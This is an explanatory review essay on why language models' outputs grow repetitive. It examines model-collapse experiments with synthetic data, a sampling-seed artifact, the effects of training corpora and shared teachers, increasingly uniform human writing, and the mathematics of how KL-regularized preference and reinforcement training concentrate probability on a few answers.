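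In another test, the training set grew just as fast but contained only synthetic stories from the latest model. Performance still got worse, though more slowly, so having more data wasn't the whole reason.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the result with linear regression, where each generation's random errors pass into the next generation's data. If new data replaces the old, every generation adds the same amount of error and the total grows without limit. If data accumulates, the i-th batch is only 1/i of the training set, and the error it adds shrinks in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded.

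The table of answers behaves the same way. Suppose each generation adds 100 draws to the pool instead of replacing it. The chance that two draws differ falls by one part in 400 in the first generation, one in 900 in the second and one in 1,600 in the third, and the total loss never reaches 1%. When each generation replaced the pool, the same chance fell by 63% in 100 generations. The original answers also stay in the training data, so none of them can vanish.

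This result may not apply to diversity. The "real" stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment didn't cover the full range of human writing, and it measured prediction error rather than variety. A parallel experiment on pictures of faces did look at variety, and there accumulating data slowed the collapse but didn't stop it. Later generations still produced both men and women, but seemed to have stopped producing glasses and accessories. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation study, acknowledged in 2025 that they knew of no work connecting other forms of collapse, such as the loss of rare data, to how data accumulates.

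### Why one per cent might matter

Accumulation works against random errors, which partly cancel out. It doesn't help with an error that goes in the same direction every time. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied that case, also using linear regression. They assumed that synthetic data follows a slightly wrong pattern, and derived an approximate formula for a model's error on real data:

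error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

In this formula, n is the number of training examples, d is the number of quantities the model has to learn, σ² is the noise in the data, p is the share of examples that are synthetic, and c² is how far the synthetic pattern is from the real one. More data shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. Any fixed share of flawed synthetic data therefore keeps the error above some minimum. The paper's widely repeated claim that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse is based on this result.

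The floor can be very low because it is c² multiplied by the square of the synthetic share. It is one ten-thousandth of c² at 1% synthetic data and a quarter of c² at 50%. If σ² and c² are both 1 and the model has 100 quantities to learn, the first term takes a million examples to fall to the 1% floor. "Collapse" here means that additional data eventually stops helping, which is much less severe than a model producing nonsense about blue-tailed jackrabbits.

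Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on stories originally written by another language model. Even moderate amounts of synthetic data slowed the improvement from training on more text. The researchers expected the improvement to plateau eventually, but the experiment didn't reach that point.

The two results sound contradictory because the teams define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that keeps growing from one generation to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues mean error that stays above what real data alone would achieve. A model whose error levelled off above that mark could therefore have collapsed by the second definition but not the first. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, and describe two teams disagreeing over a graph in which an image generator's error had doubled by the fifth generation and then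 levelled off. The researchers who trained the generator called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the levelling off as evidence that accumulation prevents it.

Systematic error matters more for diversity because developers seldom sample text in exactly the proportions a model has learned. Suppose an answer has a 9% share in human text. If half the training data is human text and a model that has learned this share perfectly writes the other half at temperature 0.5, the answer's share of the combined data falls to about 5%. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would leave it at about 5%.

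### A software setting behind some fast collapses

The theory predicts a gradual decline, but some experiments have produced repetitive text within a few generations. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, traced one form of rapid collapse to how software generates random numbers. A random number generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. When vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, receives a batch of requests with one seed, it uses the same random numbers for all of them. If the next generation also uses that seed, it gets the same numbers again.

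When every text is sampled with the same seed, a word chosen by chance at one position in one text will tend to be chosen at that position in many others. Training on those texts makes the word more likely, and reusing the seed favors it again in the next generation. Liu and Han tested this loop on StableLM-2-1.6B, a small base model. In each generation, they had the model continue thousands of openings from Wikipedia and trained a fresh copy on 2,100 of the results. After three generations with the same seed throughout, the share of four-word runs that were unique had fallen from 0.98 to 0.15, and one phrase appeared in every text they examined. With a different seed for every request, the share stayed above 0.99.

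Seven models from five families lost their variety of wording under the repeated seed and kept it under separate seeds. Even with separate seeds, recursive training made five of the eight models tested drift slowly and the other three become incoherent within three generations. One of those three eventually wrote loops of brackets and punctuation, which scored as highly diverse on the measure of wording.

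Liu and Han found signs of the same problem in data from a published experiment on Gemma 2 27B, where three quarters of the texts in one generation each appeared between 54 and 60 times. They don't know how much this affected that study's conclusions, or how many other studies repeated seeds. Repeated seeds are unlikely to explain the results of Shumailov and colleagues, who used beam search, which doesn't normally use random numbers.

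### Many models instead of one

Models trained on internet text would learn from many other models' text as well as their own. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether this slows the decline. They divided a set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, so that each copy in a group learned from different passages. In every later generation, they pooled the copies' outputs, shuffled them and divided them among the copies again.

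A single model trained on all the data did best at first but got worse quickly. The group of 16 models started badly, since each had only a sixteenth of the data, and then improved. Averaged over ten generations, the group of four had the lowest perplexity. With a larger model, the best group size rose to 16. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with real text narrowed the gaps between the groups but changed the best group size very little.

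When the data is divided among more models, each model sees different text and also trains on less synthetic text per generation. Training on less of this harmful data would help even if the models were identical. Hodel and West accept that this explains part of the effect, but their further tests suggest that it can't explain all of it. They chose the number of models and again measured perplexity, so the study doesn't show that any model's answers stayed varied.

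Training on one another's outputs could also make models more alike. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analysed groups of models in which each trains on its own real data and the others' outputs. They proved a limit on how different the models can remain, which tightens as the models exchange more data.

A simple example shows how training on shared model-written text can make models more alike while making each one less repetitive. One model's real data gives a certain answer 80% of the time, and another's gives it 20% of the time. Each model then trains on an equal mix of its own real data and a pool of text from both models. The pool settles at 50%, so the models end up giving the answer 65% and 35% of the time, half as far apart as before. Each is also less predictable, because its rate is closer to 50%. The example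 assumes fair sampling and perfect learning, and Wei and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data and small images, not on language.

### Learning once from a teacher

Developers often use synthetic data for distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Microsoft, for example, trained Orca on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Distillation needn't involve a loop, because a company can train a student once, and the student's text may never be used to train another model.

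If a student model learns from 1,000 of a teacher's answers to one question, the expected chance that two of its own answers differ is only 0.1% lower than the teacher's because of sampling. But the student also reproduces any narrowness in the teacher's answers. If the teacher names oak in 95% of its answers about trees, the student will do much the same after a single round of distillation, even if no diversity is lost in training. Recursive training, by contrast, starts with varied human text and loses that variety over successive rounds.

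Asking the teacher model for more examples doesn't necessarily add variety. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) distinguishes model collapse from repetition within a single data-generation project. Developers may send a model hundreds of separate batches of requests. The model has no memory of earlier batches, so it keeps producing its most likely ideas.

*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, reports a similar problem in building a training corpus of almost 80 billion tokens from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. When the team prompted one large model for questions about the articles, the phrasings and formats were narrow even when the instructions varied. They instead trained a smaller model to write the questions, and for each one randomly drew attributes such as the type of question, its difficulty, its style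 and the sort of person asking. This made the questions differ in ways the model wouldn't have produced by itself.

The models trained on this corpus were capable for their size. One with about 600 million parameters came within 0.7 points of a similar Qwen model on open-ended tests, using far less training text. It also beat otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDFs by more than ten points. These results show that synthetic data needn't ruin a model, but the tests measured knowledge and skill, and a model could do well on them even if its outputs varied little. Whether several teacher models would give a student model more varied outputs than one would depends on how broad the training data is.

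### From laboratory loops to deployed models

Companies train new models on more than the previous model's output. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that training sets are growing, filters are improving and real text remains available even as its share falls. On those assumptions, they don't expect runaway error or useless models. They do expect some rare data to disappear, though they can't say how much or how quickly. The experiments also used models thousands of times smaller than commercial ones and ran for up to ten or twenty generations, many more than the number of model generations since chatbots became common.

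Post-training is more exposed to this narrowing than base-model training because its datasets are smaller and partly model-written, and developers select the answers they consider best. Selection removes errors, but in the experiment by Guo and colleagues it also removed variety. A company that uses its current assistant to write examples for the next one comes closer to the repeated training in laboratory experiments, although it can still add human examples or change the instructions in each round.

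These experiments measured prediction error, benchmark scores, or variety across responses to different prompts. The researchers didn't ask each generation of models the same open-ended question many times and count the different answers, so the results can't show how much of the repetition in *Artificial Hivemind* comes from synthetic data. Even a large rise in perplexity wouldn't show whether a model had become more likely to give a particular answer, such as calling time a river.

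The timing also counts against recursion as the main cause, since two cases of repetition appeared before many generations of models could have trained on one another. ChatGPT was already repeating its 25 jokes in early 2023, when the web contained little chatbot text for it to learn from, and text-davinci-002 was giving its stock answer about bugs in 2022.

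## Does a narrow training corpus make a model's outputs narrow?

A corpus can be narrow or broad whether people or a model wrote it. A million rental contracts written by people would be a very narrow corpus. A model can write a fairly broad one if its developers deliberately build in variety, as the PleIAs team did. An experiment that replaces human text with one model's text usually changes both who wrote the corpus and how broad it is, so it can't show which change narrowed the outputs.

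A corpus can also cover many subjects but offer only one answer on each, as an encyclopedia mostly does. A model trained on an encyclopedia could know about hundreds of thousands of topics and still compare time to a river whenever a user asks for a metaphor for time. Adding subjects to a corpus therefore doesn't necessarily make the model's answers to a given question more varied.

### What the usual citation measured

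Jiang and colleagues claim that "insufficient diversity in training data" contributes to diversity collapse, citing only *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (Chen, Waheed and colleagues, 2024). That paper addresses a different question, whether more varied synthetic text makes a language model score higher on standard tests.

The researchers extracted 620,000 topics from Wikipedia and had language models, mainly GPT-4o, write passages about them. They then trained small models, with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on mixtures of these passages and 34 billion tokens of real text. Between runs they changed the number of topics, the number of passages per topic, the style and intended reader, the model that wrote the passages, or the share of synthetic text.

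One measure of a dataset's diversity uses a language model to group similar passages, ten random passages at a time. Each round's score is the number of groups divided by the number of passages per group, and the dataset's score is the average over 5,000 rounds. Ten passages that form five pairs score 5 ÷ 2, or 2.5, while ten unrelated passages score 10.

Models trained on higher-scoring datasets got more test questions right. Passages written in varied styles for different readers gave the best results, and mixing text from several models helped slightly. Accuracy dropped when synthetic tokens outnumbered real ones.

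The tests were eight benchmarks of common sense, reading and school science, where each question has one correct answer. They can't show how many different answers a model would give to an open question, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure the variety of their models' writing.

Even the link between diversity and accuracy has other possible explanations. The smallest set of passages contained 0.58 billion tokens, so the researchers repeated it nearly eight times to reach 4.5 billion, while the largest needed almost no repetition. Training on the narrower data was therefore also more repetitive. Stronger models wrote more diverse passages, but they probably also made fewer mistakes.

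The paper is reasonable evidence that small models learn more from broad synthetic data. Using it to explain diversity collapse also requires assuming that a model trained on broader data will give a broader range of answers.

### One teacher or four

Schaffelder and Gatt (2026) came closer to testing that assumption in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* by measuring outputs directly. They point out that benchmarks like those can't detect a narrowing of outputs.

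Schaffelder and Gatt used a public collection of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers, and set aside a tenth of it for testing. In one version of the training data, a Llama model generated all the answers. In another, Llama and three models from other companies each generated a quarter of them. A third version kept the human answers. Every version used the same questions, so only the source of the answers differed. They then fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on each version.

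The table shows results for answers written by models of roughly the same size as the model being trained. Lower perplexity means the model predicts human answers better. Variety of wording is 100 minus Self-BLEU, as a percentage, across 100 of the model's answers, so a higher score means more variety.

| Fine-tuning answers from | 8B: perplexity on human answers | 8B: variety of wording | 70B: perplexity on human answers | 70B: variety of wording |
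|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.33 | 55.1 | 5.94 | 58.4 |
| Llama alone | 11.04 | 53.7 | 5.86 | 55.1 |
| Four models | 6.88 | 53.0 | 4.42 | 58.9 |
| People | 4.34 | 52.1 | 3.68 | 61.5 |

At both sizes, models trained on answers from four sources predicted human answers better than models trained on Llama's answers alone, and models trained on human answers predicted them best. The larger model's wording was most varied after training on human answers and least varied after training on Llama's. The smaller model showed the reverse order, but the differences were small.

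Schaffelder and Gatt don't report significance tests for these wording scores, but they do for the variety of wording within each answer. That variety was higher with four sources than with one in all four of their comparisons, but only two of the differences were significant. Variety of meaning barely changed, and none of those differences were significant.

None of these variety scores reveals much about diversity collapse because, as in the recursive-training experiments, the researchers didn't ask the same question repeatedly.

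Schaffelder and Gatt also measured the perplexity of the fine-tuned models' answers under the original Llama, which is higher when the answers are less predictable. For the 8B model, average perplexity was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on Llama's answers, 1.38 after training on answers from four models, and 2.68 after training on answers from people. They take the higher figures as a sign that the outputs stayed varied. But a model that always gave the same unusual answer would also score high, so perplexity measures distance from the original model more than variety.

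Another weakness of the design is that the single source and the model being trained were both always Llama models. When they were the same size, the "one source" condition amounted to training Llama on its own answers, whereas three quarters of the answers in the four-source condition came from models other than Llama. The benefit could come from the number of sources or just from using another model's answers. Training Llama on answers from one other company's model would help to separate these explanations.

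### Rare in the data, common in the stories

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, by Sil Hamilton and David Mimno of Cornell University, examined a case where a model's most frequent answers are rare in its training data. If narrow data were the main cause of narrow output, those answers should be common in the data.

Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from four models, using five minimal requests such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The words were three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations (including "keeper" and "clockmaker") and "lighthouse", which appeared in just over half the stories. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

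The models shared these words but used them at different rates. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used Elias about 12 times as often as OLMo did, while GPT-5.4 Mini favoured Mara and OLMo favoured Elara.

OLMo 3 is the only one of these models with public training data, so Hamilton and Mimno searched that data for the 11 words. The table shows how often three of them occur per million words. The second column comes from 2,700 contemporary novels, and the last two come from text in OLMo 3's training data that a classifier labelled as fiction.

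| Word | The 20,000 stories | Novels | OLMo 3 base-model fiction | OLMo 3 post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names were much more common in the post-training fiction than in novels, which makes post-training data a plausible source, but they were far rarer than in the models' own stories. Of 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 (about 3.9%) contained any of the 11 words. Not all of these were lighthouse stories, since the 11 words include "baker" and "mayor".

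The rest of the post-training fiction was varied, including fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, crude humour and adult material. OLMo 3 therefore wrote a narrow set of stories despite learning from a fairly broad one. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that models don't simply imitate the dominant patterns in their data. They speculate that alignment training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving the harmless lighthouse keeper, but defer that question to future work.

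The 11 words were more common in the stories used in later stages of post-training. They appeared in 3.0% of the stories for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those for preference training (counting only the preferred answers) and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning. A few hundred stories in the later stages might therefore have had more effect than the roughly 2,000 in the first.

Hamilton and Mimno located the stories that contain the words, but they didn't remove those stories and retrain the model to see whether Elias and Elara disappeared. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore overstate the work when they call it "an end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents. The search also covered only OLMo 3. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models probably used the same preference data, but the other three companies haven't published theirs.

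Parikh's census also covers "serendipity", the word models give most often when asked to pick one. Parikh found it in only 395 of the 2.15 million supervised fine-tuning examples for OLMo 3. One possible source is a set of examples that teach the model to use software tools, in which an imaginary random-word tool returned "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. As with the lighthouse stories, the search shows where a model could have picked up the habit but doesn't prove that it came from there.

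### Why different companies' models agree

Narrow data could make one model repetitive, but it would make different companies' models alike only if their data were narrow in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that answering the same question accounts for much of the measured similarity between models, so shared narrowness isn't needed to explain all of it. But answering the same question doesn't explain why 105 models named oak 95% of the time.

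*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares AI models' legal judgments with people's, suggests that models are probably more alike because they are trained on overlapping collections of web text, such as those drawn from the public archive Common Crawl. It also mentions their similar architectures, their shared task of predicting the next token and their overlapping alignment methods. Jiang and colleagues offer shared data pipelines and contamination by synthetic data as possible explanations. These explanations are all conjecture, because companies keep most of their training data secret.

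A simple version of the shared-text idea is that every model gives whichever answer is most common in ordinary writing. Parikh tested this by comparing the census answers with general word frequencies. The models' most common answer was the most frequent word among the possible answers in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but models named it only 4 times in 828 vegetable answers. If models had picked answers in proportion to word frequency, their most common answer would have averaged 12% of answers in a category, but it averaged 63%.

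General word frequency is a crude test because it counts every use of a word. "Carrot" might still be the most common example when people write specifically about vegetables. But common human associations don't explain the models' choices well either. The models' top answer matched people's in only five of the 14 categories with full human data. In a preliminary analysis of metaphors, Fortier and colleagues also found that frequency in the base model's training data doesn't by itself predict which metaphors a model will converge on.

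Shared text may still determine which answers are available. The human data also contained 92% of the models' top answers, and within a category, more common words tended to get more votes. It is unclear why models concentrate so heavily on the same answer.

Parikh's results for DeepSeek suggest that shared base-model training isn't enough to make models give the same answers. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but their most frequent answers differed in 40 of 96 categories. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, and V3.2 in only seven. Part of the gap comes from V3.2 sampling more widely, and it narrowed when Parikh requested temperature 0. V3.2 also had some continued training that V3-0324 lacked, so their training data wasn't identical.

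Models may also resemble each other because several companies train them on the same chatbot's answers, which would give them the same habits even if their web text differs. Open models certainly share sources in this way. Most of the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data come from logs of conversations with ChatGPT, and the names of several other datasets refer to reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

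Schaffelder and Gatt's measurements are consistent with this idea but don't prove it. The smaller Llama model had a median perplexity of 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on those of other companies' small models and 7.04 on people's, so it predicted other models' writing much better than human writing. Common teachers would produce this pattern, but so would similar post-training methods, or the fact that the models' answers were about three times as long as people's and more regular in style.

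Models from the same company are slightly more alike than other models, as we would expect if shared training matters. Parikh looked at the uncommon answers that models share and found that, for 56 of 93 models, the closest match was another model from the same company. About 43 would be expected from the models' general tendency to give common or rare answers. But excluding models from the same company from each model's comparison hardly changed the ranking of conventional and unusual models, so agreement within companies can't explain the wider agreement across companies.

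Through contamination, a model can learn from other models' outputs even if its developer never chose one as a teacher. People post chatbot text online, developers collect it with other web text, and the next base models learn from it. Wei and colleagues' analysis of groups of models shows that this could make models more alike, but they didn't test language models. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on web text from before and after ChatGPT's release and compare their answers to the same open-ended questions.

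### Is human writing becoming narrower?

Future corpora could also narrow because people's own writing changes. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, analysed more than 880,000 texts, mostly Reddit stories, local news articles from the site Patch, and abstracts of computer science preprints. The researchers scored each text for the complexity of its writing and calculated the variance of the scores for each month. A fall in this variance means that texts became more alike in complexity, though not necessarily simpler.

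After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance trended downward in all three sources. Only the news articles showed a sudden drop at the release. In the preprints, the decline had begun years earlier and then got steeper. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a news summary, describes growing AI use as reducing "the complexity of language", which confuses the amount of complexity with how much it varies.

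The researchers also estimated how much of the text was machine-written. Rises in that share preceded falls in variance on Reddit and among the preprints, but the news articles showed no significant link. Other changes over the same years could have contributed, so the evidence that AI caused the decline is only suggestive.

A controlled experiment by Sourati and colleagues strengthens the case. They had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B edit 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and report that this reduced the variance by 21–50%. The main results cover two kinds of request, and variance fell significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, request and source. It fell less, and not significantly, when Gemini rephrased Reddit stories. It rose by about 23% when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts, although this rise was significant on only one of the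 two statistical tests.

The edited texts kept their meaning by the study's measure, with 87% of similarity scores above 0.95. But a text can score high even if a small edit changes what the writer is arguing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Jaques, 2026) reports that models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. In a separate experiment, extensive AI use led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question, which would be a loss of viewpoints as well as of style.

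Editing can also make texts look like the work of a particular kind of author. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess writers' traits from their texts, then applied them to edited versions. The classifiers were less accurate on the edited versions, and more often guessed wrongly that a writer was older or that a Republican writer was a Democrat.

People may pick up chatbots' habits even when they aren't using one. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied more than 800,000 podcast episodes, screened for unscripted speech. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, a short conversation with a chatbot made participants adopt its words. These findings don't yet show a loss of variety,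 because a rare word that becomes more common can make a vocabulary more varied at first.

A mixture of edited and unedited text can likewise vary more than either kind alone. Suppose editing reduces the variance of a complexity score from 1 to 0.7, and half of all new texts are edited. If editing leaves the average score unchanged, the variance of the whole corpus falls to 0.85. If editing raises the average score of the edited texts by 1, the gap between the two groups adds 0.25 and the total rises to 1.10. The corpus's variance falls to 0.7 only when every text is edited.

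Developers have difficulty filtering out human writing that a chatbot has edited. The detector that Sourati and colleagues used works best on text written almost entirely by a model, and it is less clear how well it works on mixed text. A company could remove every fully machine-written page and still collect millions that people had drafted and a chatbot had edited. Text from before 2022 is still available, but it doesn't cover new subjects, events or slang.

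Sourati and colleagues didn't train a model on the edited texts, so the effect on future models is unknown. Their experiment also measured differences between writers, not between one model's answers to one prompt. More uniform writing would give later models fewer styles to learn from, but the lighthouse stories show that a model can learn from varied writing and still produce little variety.

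## Why would training on preferences and rewards reduce variety?

Preference training and reinforcement learning could narrow a model's answers even when its training data is varied. For the most common form of this training, researchers can calculate that a perfectly trained model would often be far more repetitive than the model it started from, though real training doesn't always produce such a perfectly trained model.

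### The objective and its optimum

Developers who use RLHF, and some who use RLVR, adjust a model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here, π is the model being trained, and π(y) is the probability that it gives the answer y to a particular prompt. The reference model, π_ref, is usually the version that training started from. Each answer's reward, R(y), comes from a reward model or a checker. The KL penalty is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows when π often gives answers that π_ref would rarely give. The penalty's weight is β.

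One model maximises this objective, and its probabilities have a simple form:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Z is the total of π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum is therefore the reference model's distribution with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled.

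No policy can do better than π_opt, because the objective can be rearranged as β log Z − β × KL(π, π_opt). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_opt. DPO needs no reward model, but it is derived from the same objective, so in theory it has the same optimum.

Suppose the reference model produces one coffee joke 60% of the time and another 40%, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. The optimal policy produces the first joke 80% of the time when β is 0.1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 0.02.

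### Small gaps in reward

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used this formula to work out how varied the optimum is. For any two answers, a and b, dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

π_opt(a) / π_opt(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

An answer's probability depends exponentially on its reward, so a small gap in reward can make one answer far more likely than another. The table shows this for two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, where one has a reward 0.1 higher.

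| β | Times likelier the higher-scoring answer becomes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.02 | 148 |
| 0.001 | about 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting. At that strength, a score gap of 0.005 would make one answer 148 times as likely as the other. No reward model can judge jokes that finely, so noise in the scores would often determine which joke the model favors, especially since reward models are less reliable when answers are about equally good. By the same arithmetic, a model can end up almost always giving an answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer.

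A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because only reward divided by β matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model might give, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but it allows an answer's probability to be one in 10⁴³, which is so low that no user would ever see that answer.

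The strength of the penalty, β, also determines whether familiar answers or better-scoring ones are more likely at the optimum. In one example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer has a reward of 0.75, and another has a reward of 1.0 but is only about a seventh as likely under the reference model. The two are equally likely at the optimum only at one value of β, roughly 0.13. Above that value the familiar answer is more likely, and below it the better-scoring one is.

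GX-Chen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on its highest-scoring samples approximates this kind of target, one that favours high rewards, without reinforcement learning. A version of this argument might therefore apply to text-davinci-002's preference for the number 97.

### Equal rewards

In RLVR, a checker typically gives every right answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer a reward of 0. Two right answers therefore get the same reward, so the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model.

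Suppose a problem has two valid methods. The reference model uses the first 45% of the time and the second 5% of the time, and gets the problem wrong the other 50% of the time. With β at 0.1, the optimal model almost never gets it wrong, and it uses the two methods 90% and 10% of the time, the same nine-to-one ratio as before training. Changing β affects how many wrong answers remain but not this ratio.

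GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second reason why the objective leads to collapse, but that description fits only if the reference model already favored one method. When the rewards are equal, the optimum uses the two methods in the same proportions as the reference model. This is close to Fortier and colleagues' view that post-training mostly reveals a convergence already present in the base model.

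### Reversing the penalty

The usual penalty, reverse KL or KL(π, π_ref), averages over the trained model's answers, so an answer the model has stopped giving adds nothing to it directly. Forward KL, or KL(π_ref, π), averages over the reference model's answers and becomes very large if the trained model nearly stops giving one of them. Reverse KL is therefore often described as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering", and some researchers have switched to forward KL, hoping to keep more variety.

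GX-Chen and colleagues derived the optimum for that case as well:

π_opt(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with the same reward have the same denominator, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. Forward KL, like reverse KL, therefore can't correct an imbalance between equally good answers.

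When rewards differ, forward KL preserves more variety than reverse KL. If two answers start at 50% each and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.02 leaves them at about 91% and 9% under forward KL, compared with 99.3% and 0.7% under reverse KL. With β at 0.001, the weaker answer has a probability of about 0.5% under forward KL, compared with about one in 10⁴³ under reverse KL. Even at 0.5%, a user who asked ten times would have a 95% chance of getting the same answer every time.

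In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the type of penalty is key to preserving diversity in RLVR and has been neglected. The formulas partly support this, since the type of penalty changes how quickly the probability of weaker answers falls. But in experiments by GX-Chen and colleagues, neither direction of KL kept a model's outputs varied without a change to the rewards.

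### How common answers pull ahead

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the loss of variety to the other half of the objective, the average reward. During training, the model learns from answers it generates. An answer it gives often produces more updates than an equally good answer it gives rarely, so the common answer becomes even more common.

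They analyse a simplified model in which each answer has its own adjustable score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. For two answers, i and j, they derive

rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's average reward at that moment. If both answers are equally good and better than average, the more common one pulls further ahead.

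The table applies the equation to a model with two right answers, each earning 1, and a wrong answer earning 0.

| Wrong answer | First right answer | Second right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 30% | 20% |
| 1% | 82% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% |

Without a KL penalty, the ratio between the right answers grows to nearly five to one by the time the model is right 99% of the time, whereas the optimum with the penalty would have kept it at three to two.

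Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call collapse inevitable even with equal rewards. The two right answers have an advantage only while the model still gives worse answers, so the drift slows as the wrong answer disappears. If every answer earned the same reward from the start, none would have an advantage and the probabilities wouldn't change. They also state that the equation holds with a KL penalty, but their proof leaves the penalty out. The penalty pulls the model back towards the reference probabilities, and they accept elsewhere in the paper that it opposes collapse.

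The argument is strongest when developers drop the KL penalty, as some do in RLVR. Every mixture of correct answers then earns the same average reward, so the objective does nothing to restore a correct answer that training has made rare.

In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues had a program move across a grid to either of two destinations with equal rewards. There were 35 routes to one and 7 to the other. They trained the program with GRPO, a widely used method that samples a group of attempts and compares their rewards, and added a bonus for randomness. The program found both destinations early on, but by the end it went to the one with 35 routes nearly every time. An answer that a model can phrase in many ways may start with a similar advantage over one with few phrasings.

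An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues fits this feedback loop better than their own formula. They prompted a small Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the two answers. Most settled on 1, the more likely answer before training. The rest apparently settled on 2, even though the optimum can never make 2 more likely than 1 when the rewards are equal. Chance events early in training, amplified as it continued, would explain both outcomes.

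Sinha and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with many valid solutions, using GRPO with a KL penalty. Repeated sampling from the trained model found only 16% of the valid cause-and-effect diagrams, 32% of the valid block structures and about 10% of the valid logical expressions. Rescaling the rewards raised all three figures considerably, so the model could produce more of the valid solutions. The comparison doesn't include Gemma before GRPO, so it doesn't show how many solutions GRPO removed.

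### Raters who prefer the familiar

Zhang and colleagues argue that small gaps in reward follow a pattern, because people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process even when a less familiar answer is just as good. They call this typicality bias. It fits older findings in psychology. For example, people come to like things they have encountered often and tend to judge easily read statements to be true.

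A reward model trained on such people's ratings would learn their bias. Zhang and colleagues write its score as

R(y) = true quality + α × log π_ref(y)

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels out. The base model's log probability stands in for familiarity, since a model trained on an enormous body of text gives typical text a high probability. The number α is the strength of the bias.

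Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum adds a factor of exp(α × log π_ref(y) / β), which is the same as π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Combined with the π_ref(y) already in the formula, it gives

π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". With no bias, γ is 1, and equally good answers keep their original ratio. Any positive bias raises γ above 1, which shifts probability from the other answers to those that were already likely.

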